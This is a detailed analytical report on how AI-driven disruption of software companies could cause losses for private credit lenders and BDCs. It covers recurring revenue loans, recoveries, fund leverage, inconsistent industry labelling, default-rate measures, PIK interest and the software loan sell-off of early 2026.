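Some restructurings mainly move the loss from one lender to another. Suppose lenders holding 60 percent of the invented company's debt, or $216 million, agree with the owner to exchange it for new debt that is repaid before the rest. If the company is later sold for $282 million, they get all their money back. The other lenders, who are owed $144 million, share the remaining $66 million and recover 46 percent. Lenders as a group still recover 78 percent.

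Deals of this kind, which lawyers call liability management exercises, can also lower the average recovery if they keep a failing company running while it loses value. Holders of high-ranking debt in companies that left bankruptcy in 2025 had their worst average recoveries in ten years, and Fitch linked this to these deals, according to Wittenberg (2026) in *Debt Deals Drop Ch. 11 Recoveries To 10-Year Low, Fitch Says*.

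Because a private credit loan has few lenders, it is easier for them to agree and harder to leave some of them out. They also tend to stay out of court. In S&P Global's *Buying Time Post-Default with Private Credit*, selective defaults, which include exchanges and other restructurings outside bankruptcy, made up half of the defaults by companies with some private credit and 43 percent of those by companies without any. Such deals can preserve a business that bankruptcy would damage, but Moody's thinks they often only postpone the loss, according to Alternative Credit Investor.

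### Recurring revenue loans

Unlike the invented borrower, a company with a recurring revenue loan may start with no earnings, so its first covenants usually concern its subscription revenue and cash. The loan later switches to an ordinary test of debt against EBITDA, usually after three to five years, according to White & Case. Lenders call this switch the "flip".

Suppose a company with $100 million of annual recurring revenue and no EBITDA borrows $170 million. When the loan flips in three years, the company's debt may not exceed 7 times EBITDA, so it will need EBITDA of about $24 million. If revenue grows by 20 percent a year, it reaches $173 million, and a margin of 14 percent is enough. If revenue does not grow, the company needs a margin of 24 percent and has to cut almost a quarter of its costs. AI could therefore cause a breach by stopping growth, even if the company loses no existing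 revenue.

The $170 million loan in this example is 1.7 times the company's recurring revenue, matching the average in KBRA's data on 102 such borrowers in March 2026. These loans equaled only 29.7 percent of the companies' estimated value, which would leave lenders a large cushion, but the estimates are uncertain. About a third of the loans had unpaid interest added to the balance. No borrower defaulted in the quarter, and four flipped to EBITDA tests. Companies that flip leave KBRA's group, so those that remain may increasingly be companies that struggle to earn a profit.

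Some of the largest buyouts used far more debt. ION Analytics' *Big software take-privates face looming ARR loan-conversion covenants*, written in late 2023, reports that lenders provided $2.5 billion for the purchase of Anaplan, a planning software company, or about 4.2 times its annual revenue of $592 million. Lenders at the time could plausibly expect to be repaid even if growth disappointed and the owner lost money, because the company could stop spending on new customers and renewals from existing subscribers would produce enough profit to service the debt. That reasoning fails if AI also leads existing subscribers to cancel or demand lower prices.

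The asset manager AllianceBernstein's *Software Recurring Revenue Lending* argues that lenders should make recurring-revenue loans only to companies they expect to become suitably profitable, and should require a set level of earnings by a set date. Results up to early 2025 suggest that many lenders chose well. Of 189 companies that KBRA assessed between 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, 31 percent had reached a good outcome, such as repaying the loan or earning healthy margins. Another 7 percent had missed a payment, restructured or needed other serious relief, and the remaining 62 percent had reached neither point. These results all predate the software sell-off of 2026.

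White & Case wrote in 2026 that several large loans would flip within the next 12 months, and that few borrowers had ever reached the flip date without either passing the test or refinancing. Lenders can postpone the flip, but they would probably ask for a minimum cash balance, more frequent reporting or protection against liability management in return.

Medallia, which sells software for collecting customer feedback, shows what can happen when lenders stop letting a borrower postpone interest payments. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it for $6.4 billion in 2021, using about $2 billion of recurring revenue debt. Interest rates rose in 2022, and Medallia paid much of its interest in kind, by adding it to the debt. Its lenders still valued the loan near its full amount until late 2024, when they reduced the share of interest that could be paid in kind and raised the rate, according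 to With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders*. In late 2025 they reportedly demanded all the interest in cash, which was more than the company earned. In June 2026 Thoma Bravo agreed to hand the company to the lenders and lost about $5 billion. The lenders agreed to reduce the debt and put in $150 million of new money. By then the funds holding the loan valued it at an average of 61 cents on the dollar.

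AI was not the original cause of Medallia's trouble. Dan Leiter of Blackstone, its largest lender, said on a podcast quoted by Creditflux that the loan had been in trouble long before anyone worried about software, and he blamed the way the buyout was carried out. Blackstone has an interest in calling the case an exception, but the dates support his account. We can learn more from Medallia about how slowly a loss can surface and how little a large equity stake guarantees than about how AI affects revenue.

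*Rethinking Risk And Value In Private Credit Disputes* (Erel and Javed, 2026) attributes the delay to the design of these loans. An ordinary borrower in difficulty breaches an earnings covenant or misses a cash payment, which prompts lenders to revalue the loan. A recurring revenue loan with PIK interest may produce neither signal because it has no earnings test and requires little cash interest. Lenders then depend on the future value of the whole company, much as shareholders do. A similar delay occurred at Pluralsight, a training software company. Its owner was already negotiating with lenders in early 2024, but most funds cut their valuations sharply only after the trouble became public that June.

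### What lenders recover from code and customer contracts

A software company's code and customer contracts can lose value quickly if it defaults. Engineers leave, and rivals tell customers that the company may not survive. White & Case notes that some customer contracts have change-of-control clauses, which a lender could trigger by taking over the company. Lenders therefore usually try to keep the business running and sell it whole.

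Recoveries on senior loans across all industries averaged 62 percent between 1983 and 2024, according to Moody's data that Chernenko and Scharfstein use. Private lenders have often recovered more. Fitch data cited in a March 2026 Bloomberg column (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026) show that most direct lenders had recovered more than three-quarters of their money after a default, though in several cases they had recovered very little. KBRA's analysts told the columnist that recoveries of 80 cents on the dollar were "long gone" for mid-sized companies. KBRA's data also show that private credit funds expected higher recoveries than syndicated lenders did a year before a default, but had lower implied recoveries at default.

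None of these averages is specific to software, and lenders have had few software defaults from which to calculate one. The most pessimistic estimate in the column comes from John Zito of Apollo, a large private credit manager, who reportedly said that a loan to a generic small or mid-sized software company might recover 20 to 40 cents on the dollar. For the invented borrower, that would mean a sale at 2 to 4 times its reduced EBITDA. A buyer would offer so little only if it expected customers to keep leaving, which is possible for a product that AI can replace but unlikely for a payroll or hospital records system. Oaktree's Armen Panossian similarly warned that some outcomes could be close to all or nothing. An average recovery of 60 percent might therefore combine some loans that lenders recover almost in full with others that are nearly worthless.

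Delay also adds to lenders' losses. Chernenko and Scharfstein assume that lenders need six quarters to collect. At a 9 percent interest rate, 78 cents received after that delay is worth about 69 cents on the day of the default.

### From loan losses to a fund's investors

A fund spreads its money over many borrowers but also uses debt, which concentrates the losses on its own investors. The loss as a share of net asset value (NAV) is:

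share of assets in software loans × share of those loans that default × share of each defaulted loan that is lost × assets divided by equity

Suppose a fund has $200 million of assets, financed with $100 million of debt and $100 million from investors, and $40 million of those assets are loans to software companies. If a quarter of those loans default and the fund loses 40 percent of the money in them, it loses $4 million. The fund still owes its own lenders $100 million, so its investors bear the whole loss, and its net asset value (NAV) falls by 4 percent.

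The inputs are reasonable for a bad but not catastrophic outcome. The median BDC in Chernenko and Scharfstein's sample has assets of about twice its debt, and a 40 percent loss matches the recovery rate in their model. A default rate of 25 percent is severe, even spread over several years, compared with Morgan Stanley's forecast of 8 percent for direct lending as a whole.

| Software share of assets | Loss on each defaulted loan | Fall in NAV |
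|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 70% | 7% |
| 40% | 40% | 8% |
| 40% | 70% | 14% |

*A quarter of software loans default in every row, and assets are twice equity.*

For comparison, unrealized losses at 51 BDCs equaled 2.35 percent of NAV in the first quarter of 2026, the steepest quarterly fall since mid-2022, according to a Reuters analysis carried by the Miami Herald. That figure covers all their investments, while the 4 percent in this example comes only from software defaults. If the fund in the example earns 9 percent on its loans and pays about 6 percent on its debt, it makes roughly $12 million a year before fees, so the $4 million loss would equal about four months of that income.

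Even a total loss on software might not take the fund past the legal limit on its debt. If all $40 million became worthless, equity would fall to $60 million against debt of $100 million. The debt-to-equity ratio would be 1.67, below the cap of 2.

Funds that start with more debt can absorb smaller losses before they breach their debt limit. At the end of March 2026, nine of the BDCs that Fitch rates had debt of at least 1.25 times equity, typically the top of their target range, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Fitch* (2026). A fund at that level has $225 million of assets for every $100 million of equity. If it wrote off a fifth of those assets, its ratio of debt to equity would rise to 2.27. It would still own more than it owed, but a BDC that breaches the limit can't borrow or pay dividends, as Chernenko and Scharfstein explain.

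The formula includes only loans that default. If investors demand higher returns on risky debt, a fund may also have to mark down loans whose borrowers pay on time, and those markdowns reduce its equity just as defaults do. The markdowns reverse if the loans are repaid, but the fund may come under pressure before then.

A fund's lenders can apply that pressure before the fund reaches the legal cap. Bank credit agreements often set limits similar to the cap or stricter, and a breach lets the bank demand repayment or take the loans pledged as collateral. Banks have often preferred to wait. During the 2008 financial crisis, two of the largest BDCs, Allied Capital and American Capital, exceeded their limits for several quarters while lenders waived the covenants. Both eventually reduced their debt, and the banks lost nothing on these loans.

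Withdrawals can strain a fund much more than defaults do. After the $4 million loss, the fund in the example has equity of $96 million and a debt-to-equity ratio of 1.04. If investors then withdraw 5 percent of NAV in each of four quarters and the fund borrows to pay them, equity drops to $78 million, debt rises to $118 million, and the ratio reaches 1.51. Fitch tested the BDCs it rates against both withdrawals and lower valuations, and all of them stayed below a ratio of 2 (Alternative Credit Investor, *Fitch says non-traded BDCs can withstand redemptions surge*, 2026). To keep its ratio from rising at all, a fund has to pay departing investors from cash, loan repayments or loan sales.

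## How much has been lent to software companies, and by whom?

How much a fund could lose on software depends first on how much of its money it has lent to software companies. For BDCs, published estimates of that share range from about 20 to 35 percent. The highest comes from the bank UBS, which estimated in early 2026 that 35 percent of BDC portfolios faced disruption from AI, according to a post by Tunguz (2026).

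| Source | Date | Lending covered | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalos and colleagues | End of 2025 | Loans held by about 170 BDCs | Software companies | $115 billion, 21% |
| Wang and Fischer | September 2025 | Investments of 155 BDCs | Any company that provides its main service through software | $153 billion, 29% |
| KBRA, in Alternative Credit Investor | February 2026 | Debt of over 2,400 mid-sized borrowers, held by CLOs, BDCs and direct lending funds | Software companies, by KBRA's own classification | $224 billion, 22% |
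| BIS | End of 2025 | All direct loans by private credit funds | SaaS companies only | Over $500 billion, 19% |
| Banegas and colleagues | Since 2020 | New US loans | Software companies | 21% of private credit, 16% of leveraged loans |
| UBS, in Tunguz | Early 2026 | BDC portfolios | Investments facing AI disruption | 35% |

### Why the estimates differ

Avalos and colleagues studied almost the same funds as Wang and Fischer, only three months later, but their total is about $38 billion lower. Most of the gap probably comes from how they defined a software company. Avalos and colleagues used PitchBook's industry categories. Wang and Fischer, who work for the research firm Octus, searched business descriptions, partly using AI, and included companies that BDCs list under information technology, business services or health care technology. A company that sells billing software to clinics could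 therefore be a health care company in one count and a software company in the other.

The BIS counted only loans to SaaS companies, which leaves out software sold in other ways, but its total is by far the largest because it covered much more lending. If $500 billion is 19 percent of direct loans, all direct loans come to about $2.6 trillion, nearly twice the $1.4 trillion that Banegas and colleagues estimate for US private credit. Dividing the $500 billion by the US total therefore gives a misleading 36 percent. Nineteen percent of the US total would be about $270 billion. Most of the SaaS lending is new, since the BIS put it at almost $8 billion in 2015.

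Banegas and colleagues measured new loans rather than loans outstanding. A company that borrowed $200 million in 2021 and refinanced it with a loan of the same size in 2024 adds $400 million to issuance but owes only $200 million. Software's share of new lending also changes much faster than its share of the loans funds already hold. In *Private Credit: The Software Space Is Becoming a Tougher Sell for Lenders*, Morningstar's Vukelj (2026) cites estimates that software made up 27 percent of direct lending to private equity-owned companies in 2020 and 2022, 22 percent in 2025, and 15 percent in 2026 up to early October. Suppose a fund has 25 percent of its loans in software, borrowers repay a fifth of all its loans in a year, and the fund relends the money, 15 percent of it to software companies. Its software share falls only to 23 percent.

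The UBS estimate is higher than any count of software loans, so it presumably includes other industries that AI could disrupt. Business services is the largest sector in BDC portfolios, and Avalos and colleagues think AI might affect it too. But many software companies face little danger. If the third of companies that KBRA judged to have relatively high AI risk owed a third of the $224 billion of software debt in its portfolio, about $75 billion would be at relatively high risk, or 7 percent of all the debt it assesses. Private credit's exposure to AI could thus be 7 percent or 35 percent, depending on how much danger a borrower must face before an analyst counts it.

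### How lenders label software companies

BDCs choose their own industry labels and often label the same company differently. *Private Credit's Software Bet Is Even Bigger Than It Appears* (Bloomberg News, 2026) compared thousands of holdings at seven large BDCs. Sixth Street lists Pricefx, which sells pricing software, under business services. Golub lists Restaurant365, which sells back-office software to restaurants, under food products, while Ares lists it under software. Apollo lists Kaseya, which sells IT management software, under specialty retail. Blue Owl lists at least four companies under software in its technology fund but under chemicals, business services, or infrastructure and environmental services in its largest listed BDC.

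Sorting borrowers by the customers they serve shows risks that a software label would hide. Restaurant365, for example, would suffer if many restaurants closed. Funds also sorted borrowers this way before anyone worried about AI. But the practice now makes some portfolios look more diversified than they are. A fund that reports three loans, in food products, specialty retail and business services, may have made all three to software companies. Sixth Street does not report software as a category, but it acknowledges in its filings that many of its borrowers mainly provide software.

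Bloomberg News found at least 250 investments, worth more than $9 billion, that at least one of the seven BDCs had not labeled as software, even though another lender, the owner or the company itself had. These investments make up less than 2 percent of all BDC assets, so they explain only a small part of the gap between 21 and 29 percent. The Wall Street Journal found a larger discrepancy in four big funds run by Apollo, Ares, Blackstone and Blue Owl. The funds reported an average of about 19 percent in software, but the newspaper counted about 25 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Private Credit Funds Understating Their Exposure to Software Struggles* (2026). In the earlier example of a fund's losses, that difference would raise the fall in NAV from 3.8 to 5 percent.

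Banegas and colleagues, economists at the central bank, face the same problem. In the data they use, the whole technology sector made up 16 percent of private credit issuance in 2025, less than the 21 percent they report for software alone since 2020. The different periods may explain part of the gap, but the economists also warn that software borrowers may be classified under the industries they specialize in.

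Fund managers' public statements are even harder to compare. Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, said in February 2026 that software accounted for roughly 40 percent of private credit to private equity-owned companies, far above the 27 percent peak that Vukelj cites. Apollo was telling investors at the time that it had reduced its own software exposure, and a high industry figure makes that record look better. Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* reports that Ares said software's share of its portfolios was well below the industry average. Yet Tunguz puts software at 23 percent of Ares Capital, the largest BDC, slightly above the 20 percent that Barclays estimates for BDCs as a group. Both claims about Ares can be true because it also manages many other funds.

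### Software's share of leveraged loans

Published figures for software's share of leveraged loans range from 12 to about 16 percent, even though the market has a standard benchmark, the Morningstar LSTA US Leveraged Loan Index. Morningstar Indexes, the index provider, put the share at nearly 13 percent in March 2026 (*Leveraged Loan Liquidity*, 2026) and 12 percent in August (*New Indexes Reveal the Impact of Software on US Leveraged Loans*, 2026).

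The higher figures seem to use a wider category, "software and services", which also includes IT consultants and outsourcing companies. Arora (2026), in *Morningstar Leveraged Loan Index Monitor*, puts software at 19 percent of the index's B-rated loans, and B-rated loans at 64 percent of the index. B-rated software loans alone would then be 12 percent of the index, and adding software loans with other ratings probably brings the total to around 15 percent. PitchBook's *Software at a Crossroads* (2026) mentions a software loan market of $235 billion. That is about 16 percent of the index's $1.48 trillion market value, so it probably reflects the wider category too. For software companies alone, the better figure is 12 to 13 percent of the index, or roughly $180 billion to $190 billion.

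Software makes up a much larger share of the riskiest leveraged loans than of the market as a whole. By Arora's count, it accounts for 27 percent of loans rated CCC, which are close to default or highly vulnerable to it, and only 7 percent of loans rated BB, which are among the highest-rated in the market. A fund that specializes in low-rated loans could therefore have twice the index's software share without choosing to bet on software.

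Software companies owe roughly $470 billion to $640 billion in the two US markets combined, if software makes up 21 to 29 percent of private credit and 12 to 16 percent of leveraged loans. This estimate assumes that other private credit lenders have the same software share as BDCs, and it counts some loans twice because BDCs also own leveraged loans. If a quarter of these loans defaulted and lenders lost 40 percent of the money in them, the losses would be $47 billion to $64 billion. Losses of that size would do the most harm if they fell on a few lenders, or on many lenders at the same time.

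### Many funds lend to the same companies

About 60 percent of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10 percent in 2015, according to Avalos and colleagues. The five largest BDC lenders hold around 37 percent of all BDC software loans, or about $43 billion, and the ten largest hold more than half. PitchBook found that BDCs with more than $5 billion in assets put a larger share of their money into software and IT services than smaller BDCs do.

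Splitting loans among funds protects each fund if one borrower fails, but much less if many fail together. Suppose ten funds have $100 million each, half of it borrowed, and ten software companies each need a loan of $100 million. If each fund lends to a different company and one company defaults, with 40 percent of the loan lost, its lender loses $40 million of its $50 million in equity. If each fund instead lends $10 million to every company, the same default costs each fund $4 million, which all of them can absorb.

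Suppose that AI takes customers from five of the ten companies and all five default. The total loss is $200 million whether or not the funds share loans. If each fund had lent to one company, five funds would be close to failing, but the other five would be unharmed and could lend to new borrowers or buy loans from the struggling funds. With shared loans, every fund loses $20 million, and its ratio of debt to equity rises from 1 to 1.67. No fund exceeds the legal cap of 2, but all ten are likely to stop making new loans at the same time. Overlap therefore makes any one fund less likely to collapse but raises the chance that all of them cut lending at once, which would affect a sound borrower outside the software industry more than the collapse of a single fund.

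An investor who spreads money over several BDCs also gets less diversification than the number of funds suggests. When one fund's quarterly filing marks down a loan that other funds also hold, investors in those funds can see whether their own manager still values it higher.

The count of seven BDCs may overstate how many lenders have independently judged a borrower, because one manager can run several BDCs. For example, the four companies that Blue Owl labels in two ways borrow from two BDCs run by one manager. In a restructuring, seven unrelated lenders would find it harder to agree than the usual one or two. If two or three managers control the seven funds, agreement may still be easy, but one manager's mistake then affects several funds.

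Only non-traded BDCs face withdrawals, and Avalos and colleagues estimate that they hold roughly a quarter of BDCs' software loans, or about $29 billion.

The BIS estimate that non-traded BDCs hold $29 billion of software loans looks low beside other figures. The Federal Reserve puts the gross assets of perpetual BDCs at $306 billion, more than half of all BDC assets. If perpetual BDCs held $29 billion of software loans, software would be about 9 percent of their assets, and the other BDCs would need around 35 percent of theirs in software to account for the rest of the sector's software lending. Ares Capital, the largest listed fund, has 23 percent. The BIS economists may define non-traded BDCs more narrowly than the Federal Reserve defines perpetual ones. If perpetual BDCs had the same software share as other BDCs, they would hold about $64 billion of software loans, so the software lending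 exposed to withdrawals could be more than twice the BIS estimate.

### How well BDCs represent other private credit funds

BDCs make about a fifth of US direct loans, according to the BIS. Their share looks closer to two-fifths when their $550 billion of assets is compared with the Federal Reserve economists' narrower total of $1.4 trillion, though some of those assets are not private credit loans. On either measure, most private credit comes from lenders that do not publish their holdings. If those lenders put the same share of their loans into software as BDCs do, they hold perhaps $180 billion to $250 billion of US software loans that outsiders cannot examine individually.

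Avalos and colleagues argue that BDCs are broadly representative of direct lenders, because software makes up 21 percent of BDCs' loans and SaaS makes up 19 percent of all direct loans. However, these figures use different definitions of the sector. The BIS found that SaaS made up a little over 15 percent of BDCs' loans in 2025, compared with 19 percent for all direct lenders, so other funds may be somewhat more exposed than BDCs.

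Evidence from other kinds of lenders suggests a similar average share. S&P Global Ratings puts software at 19 percent of middle-market CLO portfolios, according to Advisor Perspectives. KBRA's 22 percent covers CLOs and direct lending funds as well as BDCs, and its analysts could read the borrowers' financial statements and loan agreements instead of relying on managers' labels. The figure includes only loans KBRA has been able to assess, but these total about $1 trillion, so it is probably the best single estimate for mid-sized companies.

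The BIS found that only a third of private credit funds have lent to SaaS companies, so the average share conceals large differences between funds. If the funds that have were of average size, SaaS would have to make up 57 percent of their loans for the overall share to be 19 percent. They are probably larger than average, which would make the true figure lower, but some private funds must still have a far larger share of their loans in software than a typical BDC.

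Funds with similar software shares can also hold loans of different quality. Two funds may each have 20 percent in software, one in payroll systems and the other in tools for drafting advertisements. An analyst can check BDCs' holdings loan by loan and see which BDCs share a borrower. Nobody outside the industry can do the same for private debt funds, so they could share more or fewer borrowers than BDCs do.

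### Europe and the United Kingdom

Europe's private credit industry is much smaller, and less is known about its software loans. Funds managed from the euro area had about €100 billion of private credit assets in 2025, according to *Stress in global private credit markets*, a European Central Bank study by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026). That figure understates how much European companies depend on private credit, because euro area companies get about 70 percent of their private credit from funds based elsewhere. Euro area investors also place around 60 percent of their private credit investments in foreign funds. A German pension fund could therefore lose money on a software company in Texas, and a software company in Munich could lose access to credit if investors withdraw from an American fund.

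Cera and colleagues find that software is the largest part of the IT industry in global private credit deals, but they have no complete count of what European lenders hold. Estimates of the market's size also vary depending on whether they use the location of the manager, the fund's legal home, or the location of the investors or borrowers. They call for a common international definition of private credit because without one, authorities may underestimate direct exposures.

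The evidence on European leveraged loans is firmer. Arora puts software at 10 percent of the B-rated loans in Morningstar's European index, 11 percent of the CCC-rated loans and none of the BB-rated ones. Since B-rated loans make up 82 percent of the index, software's overall share must be between about 8 and 10 percent, or roughly €30 billion of a €332 billion market. European leveraged loan investors are less exposed to software than American ones, both in total amount and as a share of their loans.

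The best-known UK figure comes from the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, which estimates that UK banks have £173 billion of exposure to private market funds and to highly indebted companies owned by private equity. These funds also invest in infrastructure, real estate and venture capital, so software loans make up only an unknown part of the total.

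## Are software loans going bad, and what do market prices say?

Few software companies have missed payments on these loans so far. Fitch's default rate for software borrowers in private credit fell during 2026, while the prices of traded software loans dropped. The default rate counts only defaults that have already happened, while prices reflect what investors expect over the remaining years of a loan, so prices can fall for some time without a rise in defaults.

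### Loan performance from late 2025 to late 2026

Avalos and colleagues found that less than 1 percent of BDCs' software loans were behind on payments at the end of 2025, a smaller share than among the BDCs' other loans. Fitch recorded no software defaults that year among the companies it rates privately, according to The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026). The default rate for the whole group was 9.2 percent, up from 3.6 percent in 2023 (GlobeSt, 2026).

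Fitch's zero may leave out some software companies, because the agency assigns them to the industry they sell to where it can.

Strain in software loans showed up first in their valuations. ACC's *Private Credit Q1 2026 Quarterly Update* (2026) uses data from Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank that values private loans. In the first quarter of 2026, only 1.4 percent of software borrowers were in default, compared with 8.6 percent of health care borrowers. But 64 percent of software loans lost value in the quarter, about twice the share for other loans. About 90 percent of these markdowns were small, at less than 2.5 percent of the loan's face value.

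PitchBook's *Private Credit Monitor* (2026) counted 538 BDC borrowers with signs of credit pressure in March, 15 percent more than in December. Software was the most stressed group, although half of the 538 companies were still paying all their interest in cash. More loans at the largest listed BDCs were also going on non-accrual, meaning the lender stops counting interest as income because it doubts the borrower will pay.

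In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that bad loans at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub had reached their highest level since at least 2021. *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026) reports that 2.8 percent of loans at Blue Owl's flagship fund were in default in the second quarter. Most of the troubled borrowers were in health care or businesses exposed to oil prices. *私募信贷风险暗涌* (Long), an account of the same analysis, names the dental services company Affordable Care and the plastic film maker Loparex. Funds run by Ares, Golub and KKR had also added borrowers to their watch lists of companies that may struggle to pay.

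Marc Lipschultz, co-chief executive of Blue Owl, said that the firm's watch list had hardly changed in a year and that software companies were among its most profitable borrowers. David Golub, co-chief executive of Golub Capital, thought that a credit cycle was clearly under way, though not an especially bad one. Golub's view deserves more weight because managers have an incentive to reassure their investors.

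Fitch's broader private credit default rate reached a record 6.3 percent in the 12 months to August. *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector* (Noto, 2026) reports that the rate for software was 0.6 percent, the lowest of any major sector and down from 2.0 percent a year earlier. Funds Society reports that the software rate had been 7.5 percent in January 2025, long before the software sell-off.

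The recent software default rates are based on very few companies. Fitch tracks about 1,300 borrowers across all industries, according to Yang's *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*. Perhaps 160 of them are software companies, so a rate of 0.6 percent would be a single default. The drop from 1.2 percent in July would mean only that one older default had dropped out of the 12-month window.

*Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that defaults in Houlihan Lokey's data rose from 0.8 to 1.5 percent of loan principal in the third quarter. Covenant breaches accounted for about 98 percent of the increase. Health care was again the worst sector, with 4.6 percent of principal and 7.1 percent of borrowers in default. Houlihan Lokey's Cindy Ma said these companies were generally not shrinking. They had borrowed to buy other companies, and their debt had grown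 faster than the earnings they bought.

A quarter earlier, Houlihan Lokey (2026) had placed software among the industries with the lowest default rates. The median software borrower's EBITDA was 20 percent higher than when the loan was made.

By September, however, software stood out among loans that investors or managers considered distressed. Nearly 10 percent of the largest BDCs' investments were in companies where at least one loan or other holding was distressed, according to PitchBook's *Distressed & Defaults*. Software loans and second-lien loans, which rank behind other debt secured on the same assets, together accounted for 89 percent of the increase in distressed debt over the year.

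### Why the default rates disagree

Published default rates differ mainly because they count different events.

| Source | Period | All borrowers | Software | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalos and colleagues | End of 2025 | Higher than software | Under 1% | BDC loans behind on payments |
| Houlihan Lokey, in ACC | First quarter of 2026 | 3.7% of borrowers, 1.4% of principal, over 12 months | 1.4% of borrowers | Missed payments and covenant breaches |
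| Fitch, in Noto | 12 months to August 2026 | 6.3% of borrowers | 0.6% of borrowers | Missed payments, deferred interest and distressed extensions |
| Houlihan Lokey, in Noto | Third quarter of 2026 | 3.7% of borrowers, 1.5% of principal | – | Missed payments and covenant breaches |
| PitchBook | October 2026 | 0.55% | – | Missed payments on leveraged loans |

A company whose debt rises to 8.1 times EBITDA when its covenant allows 8 is in technical default, even if it pays its interest on time. Houlihan Lokey includes such defaults in its count, but PitchBook's payment default rate excludes them. Chris Cessna of Houlihan Lokey calls such a breach an early warning that often leads to a waiver or an amended loan. The near doubling in the third quarter is therefore more a sign of weaker earnings than of losses. Counts of covenant breaches may also miss trouble at software companies, because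 recurring revenue loans have no earnings test in their first years.

Fitch's rate is higher because it includes deals that spare a struggling borrower from missing a payment. PIK and other interest deferrals made up 47 percent of default events in the year to August, while outright payment defaults made up only 8 percent. Maturity extensions made up 45 percent of the events in August. A software company that needs an extension in 2028 won't enter Fitch's rate until then, however weak its business is today.

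Default rates are higher when counted by borrower than by dollar, because small companies default more often. In Houlihan Lokey's second-quarter data, 2.5 percent of borrowers and 0.8 percent of principal were in default, so the average defaulted loan was about a third the size of the average loan. By the third quarter, it was about two-fifths the size. The share of principal is a better guide to investors' losses than the share of borrowers, which shows how widespread defaults are among companies.

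The Houlihan Lokey figures do not form one series either. The bank's rates for the 12 months to March were almost the same as its third-quarter rates, yet it describes the third-quarter rates as a near-term high. The later figures probably cover a shorter period.

The law firm Proskauer (2026), which has its own index of private loans, reported that the default rate rose from 1.84 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.46 percent in the fourth. The rate was 2.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with software stable. Weighting also affects KBRA's forecast, which has about 3.5 percent of borrowers but 2.5 percent of loans by value in default by the end of 2026, according to Private Equity Wire.

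All these measures lag behind events, because contracts delay the loss of revenue and a company can then pay interest from its cash for some time. Fund managers also decide when to put a loan on non-accrual, which reduces the fund's reported income.

### What payment-in-kind interest reveals

The share of BDC loans that pay some interest in kind rose from about 5.4 percent in early 2022 to 9.8 percent in early 2026, according to the Boston Fed research that Randall cites. Some of these borrowers negotiated the option to pay in kind when they took out the loan. A lender that adds the option later is usually helping a company that is short of cash.

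Lincoln International, an investment bank, calls the share of companies with PIK added mid-loan the "shadow default rate". It rose from 2.5 percent in late 2021 to 6.4 percent in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Houlihan Lokey measures PIK added mid-loan in dollars instead, and found it made up only 1.6 percent of all interest in the second quarter of 2026.

Both results can be right. Lincoln counts the borrowers that needed help, while Houlihan Lokey measures the cash lenders have given up, which is small so far. Suppose 100 companies each owe $10 million of interest a year, and six get permission to defer a quarter of it. Six percent of the companies then have amended PIK, but the deferred interest is $15 million out of $1 billion, or 1.5 percent.

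The evidence on PIK in software is mixed. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) counted 95 technology companies with PIK arrangements, compared with 62 in industrials and 53 in health care. But technology has many borrowers, and lenders often include PIK in recurring revenue loans from the start. Octus found that fewer software loans were paying in kind in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Avalos and colleagues found no sign that software borrowers relied on PIK more than other borrowers at the end of 2025.

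Counting every time lenders change a loan's terms, whether to add PIK interest, waive a covenant or postpone a maturity, would capture more of the strain than any of these figures. Mergers & Acquisitions' *How to Measure Trouble in 'Performing' Private Debt* (2026) suggests that private credit reporting may move toward such a count.

### The sell-off of early 2026

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released tools that automate legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks in Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Software shares fell in the United States, Europe and Asia the following week. Shares in Blue Owl dropped as much as 13 percent, and investment vehicles managed by Ares, KKR, Blackstone, TPG and Apollo lost 8 to 10 percent, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private credit firms take hit on exposure to software selloff*.

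The launch seems to have set off that week's fall, but software shares had been declining since October. Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026) reports that $17.7 billion of technology loans fell to distressed prices in the four weeks to February 4, bringing the total to $46.9 billion. Most of those four weeks came before the launch. Traders usually call a loan distressed when its price is below 80 cents on the dollar.

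The selling intensified in February, when the share of technology loans at distressed prices rose from 14.7 to 22 percent, according to Bloomberg's *DISTRESS WATCH* (2026).

Morningstar reports that software loans in the Morningstar LSTA index lost 4.17 percent that month, while the whole index lost 0.78 percent. Software made up nearly 13 percent of the index, so it accounted for about 0.54 percentage points of the index's loss. All other loans together fell only about 0.3 percent. Investors were avoiding software in particular rather than leveraged loans in general. Software loans had regained 1.36 percent by March 24.

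Loan prices differ widely between borrowers. In the wider category of software and services, the average loan price fell by almost 8 percent from mid-January, to about 89 cents on the dollar, according to Octus. Roughly 14 percent of the loans were below 80 cents. Loans to companies that AI might displace traded lower still.

Managers' valuations of private loans moved much less. Based on the markdown sizes in the ACC's data, managers cut their valuations of software loans by perhaps 1 to 2 percent on average in the first quarter. Octus found that 8.4 percent of BDC loans were valued below 90 percent of face value at the end of March. S&P Global found that about $130 billion of the $657 billion in traded loans that financed software acquisitions, or 20 percent, was priced below 90 cents on the dollar.

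Part of that gap may be justified. A market price can fall because frightened holders need to sell, and a lender that keeps a loan until the company repays it doesn't have to sell at that price. Private loans also tend to have higher spreads and more covenants. But the slow markdowns at Medallia and Pluralsight show that managers can value a loan near its full amount long after the borrower is in trouble. Octus also found in the same filings that lenders had cut the value of their software shares more sharply than that of their software loans. Shareholders bear losses before lenders do, so further loan writedowns could follow.

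### Did investors and lenders charge for software risk?

Two BIS findings seem to conflict. In March 2026, the BIS reported that BDCs with a lot of software exposure had performed about 5 percentage points worse since October 2025 than those with little. In July, Avalos and colleagues reported that investors did not discount BDCs with more software exposure.

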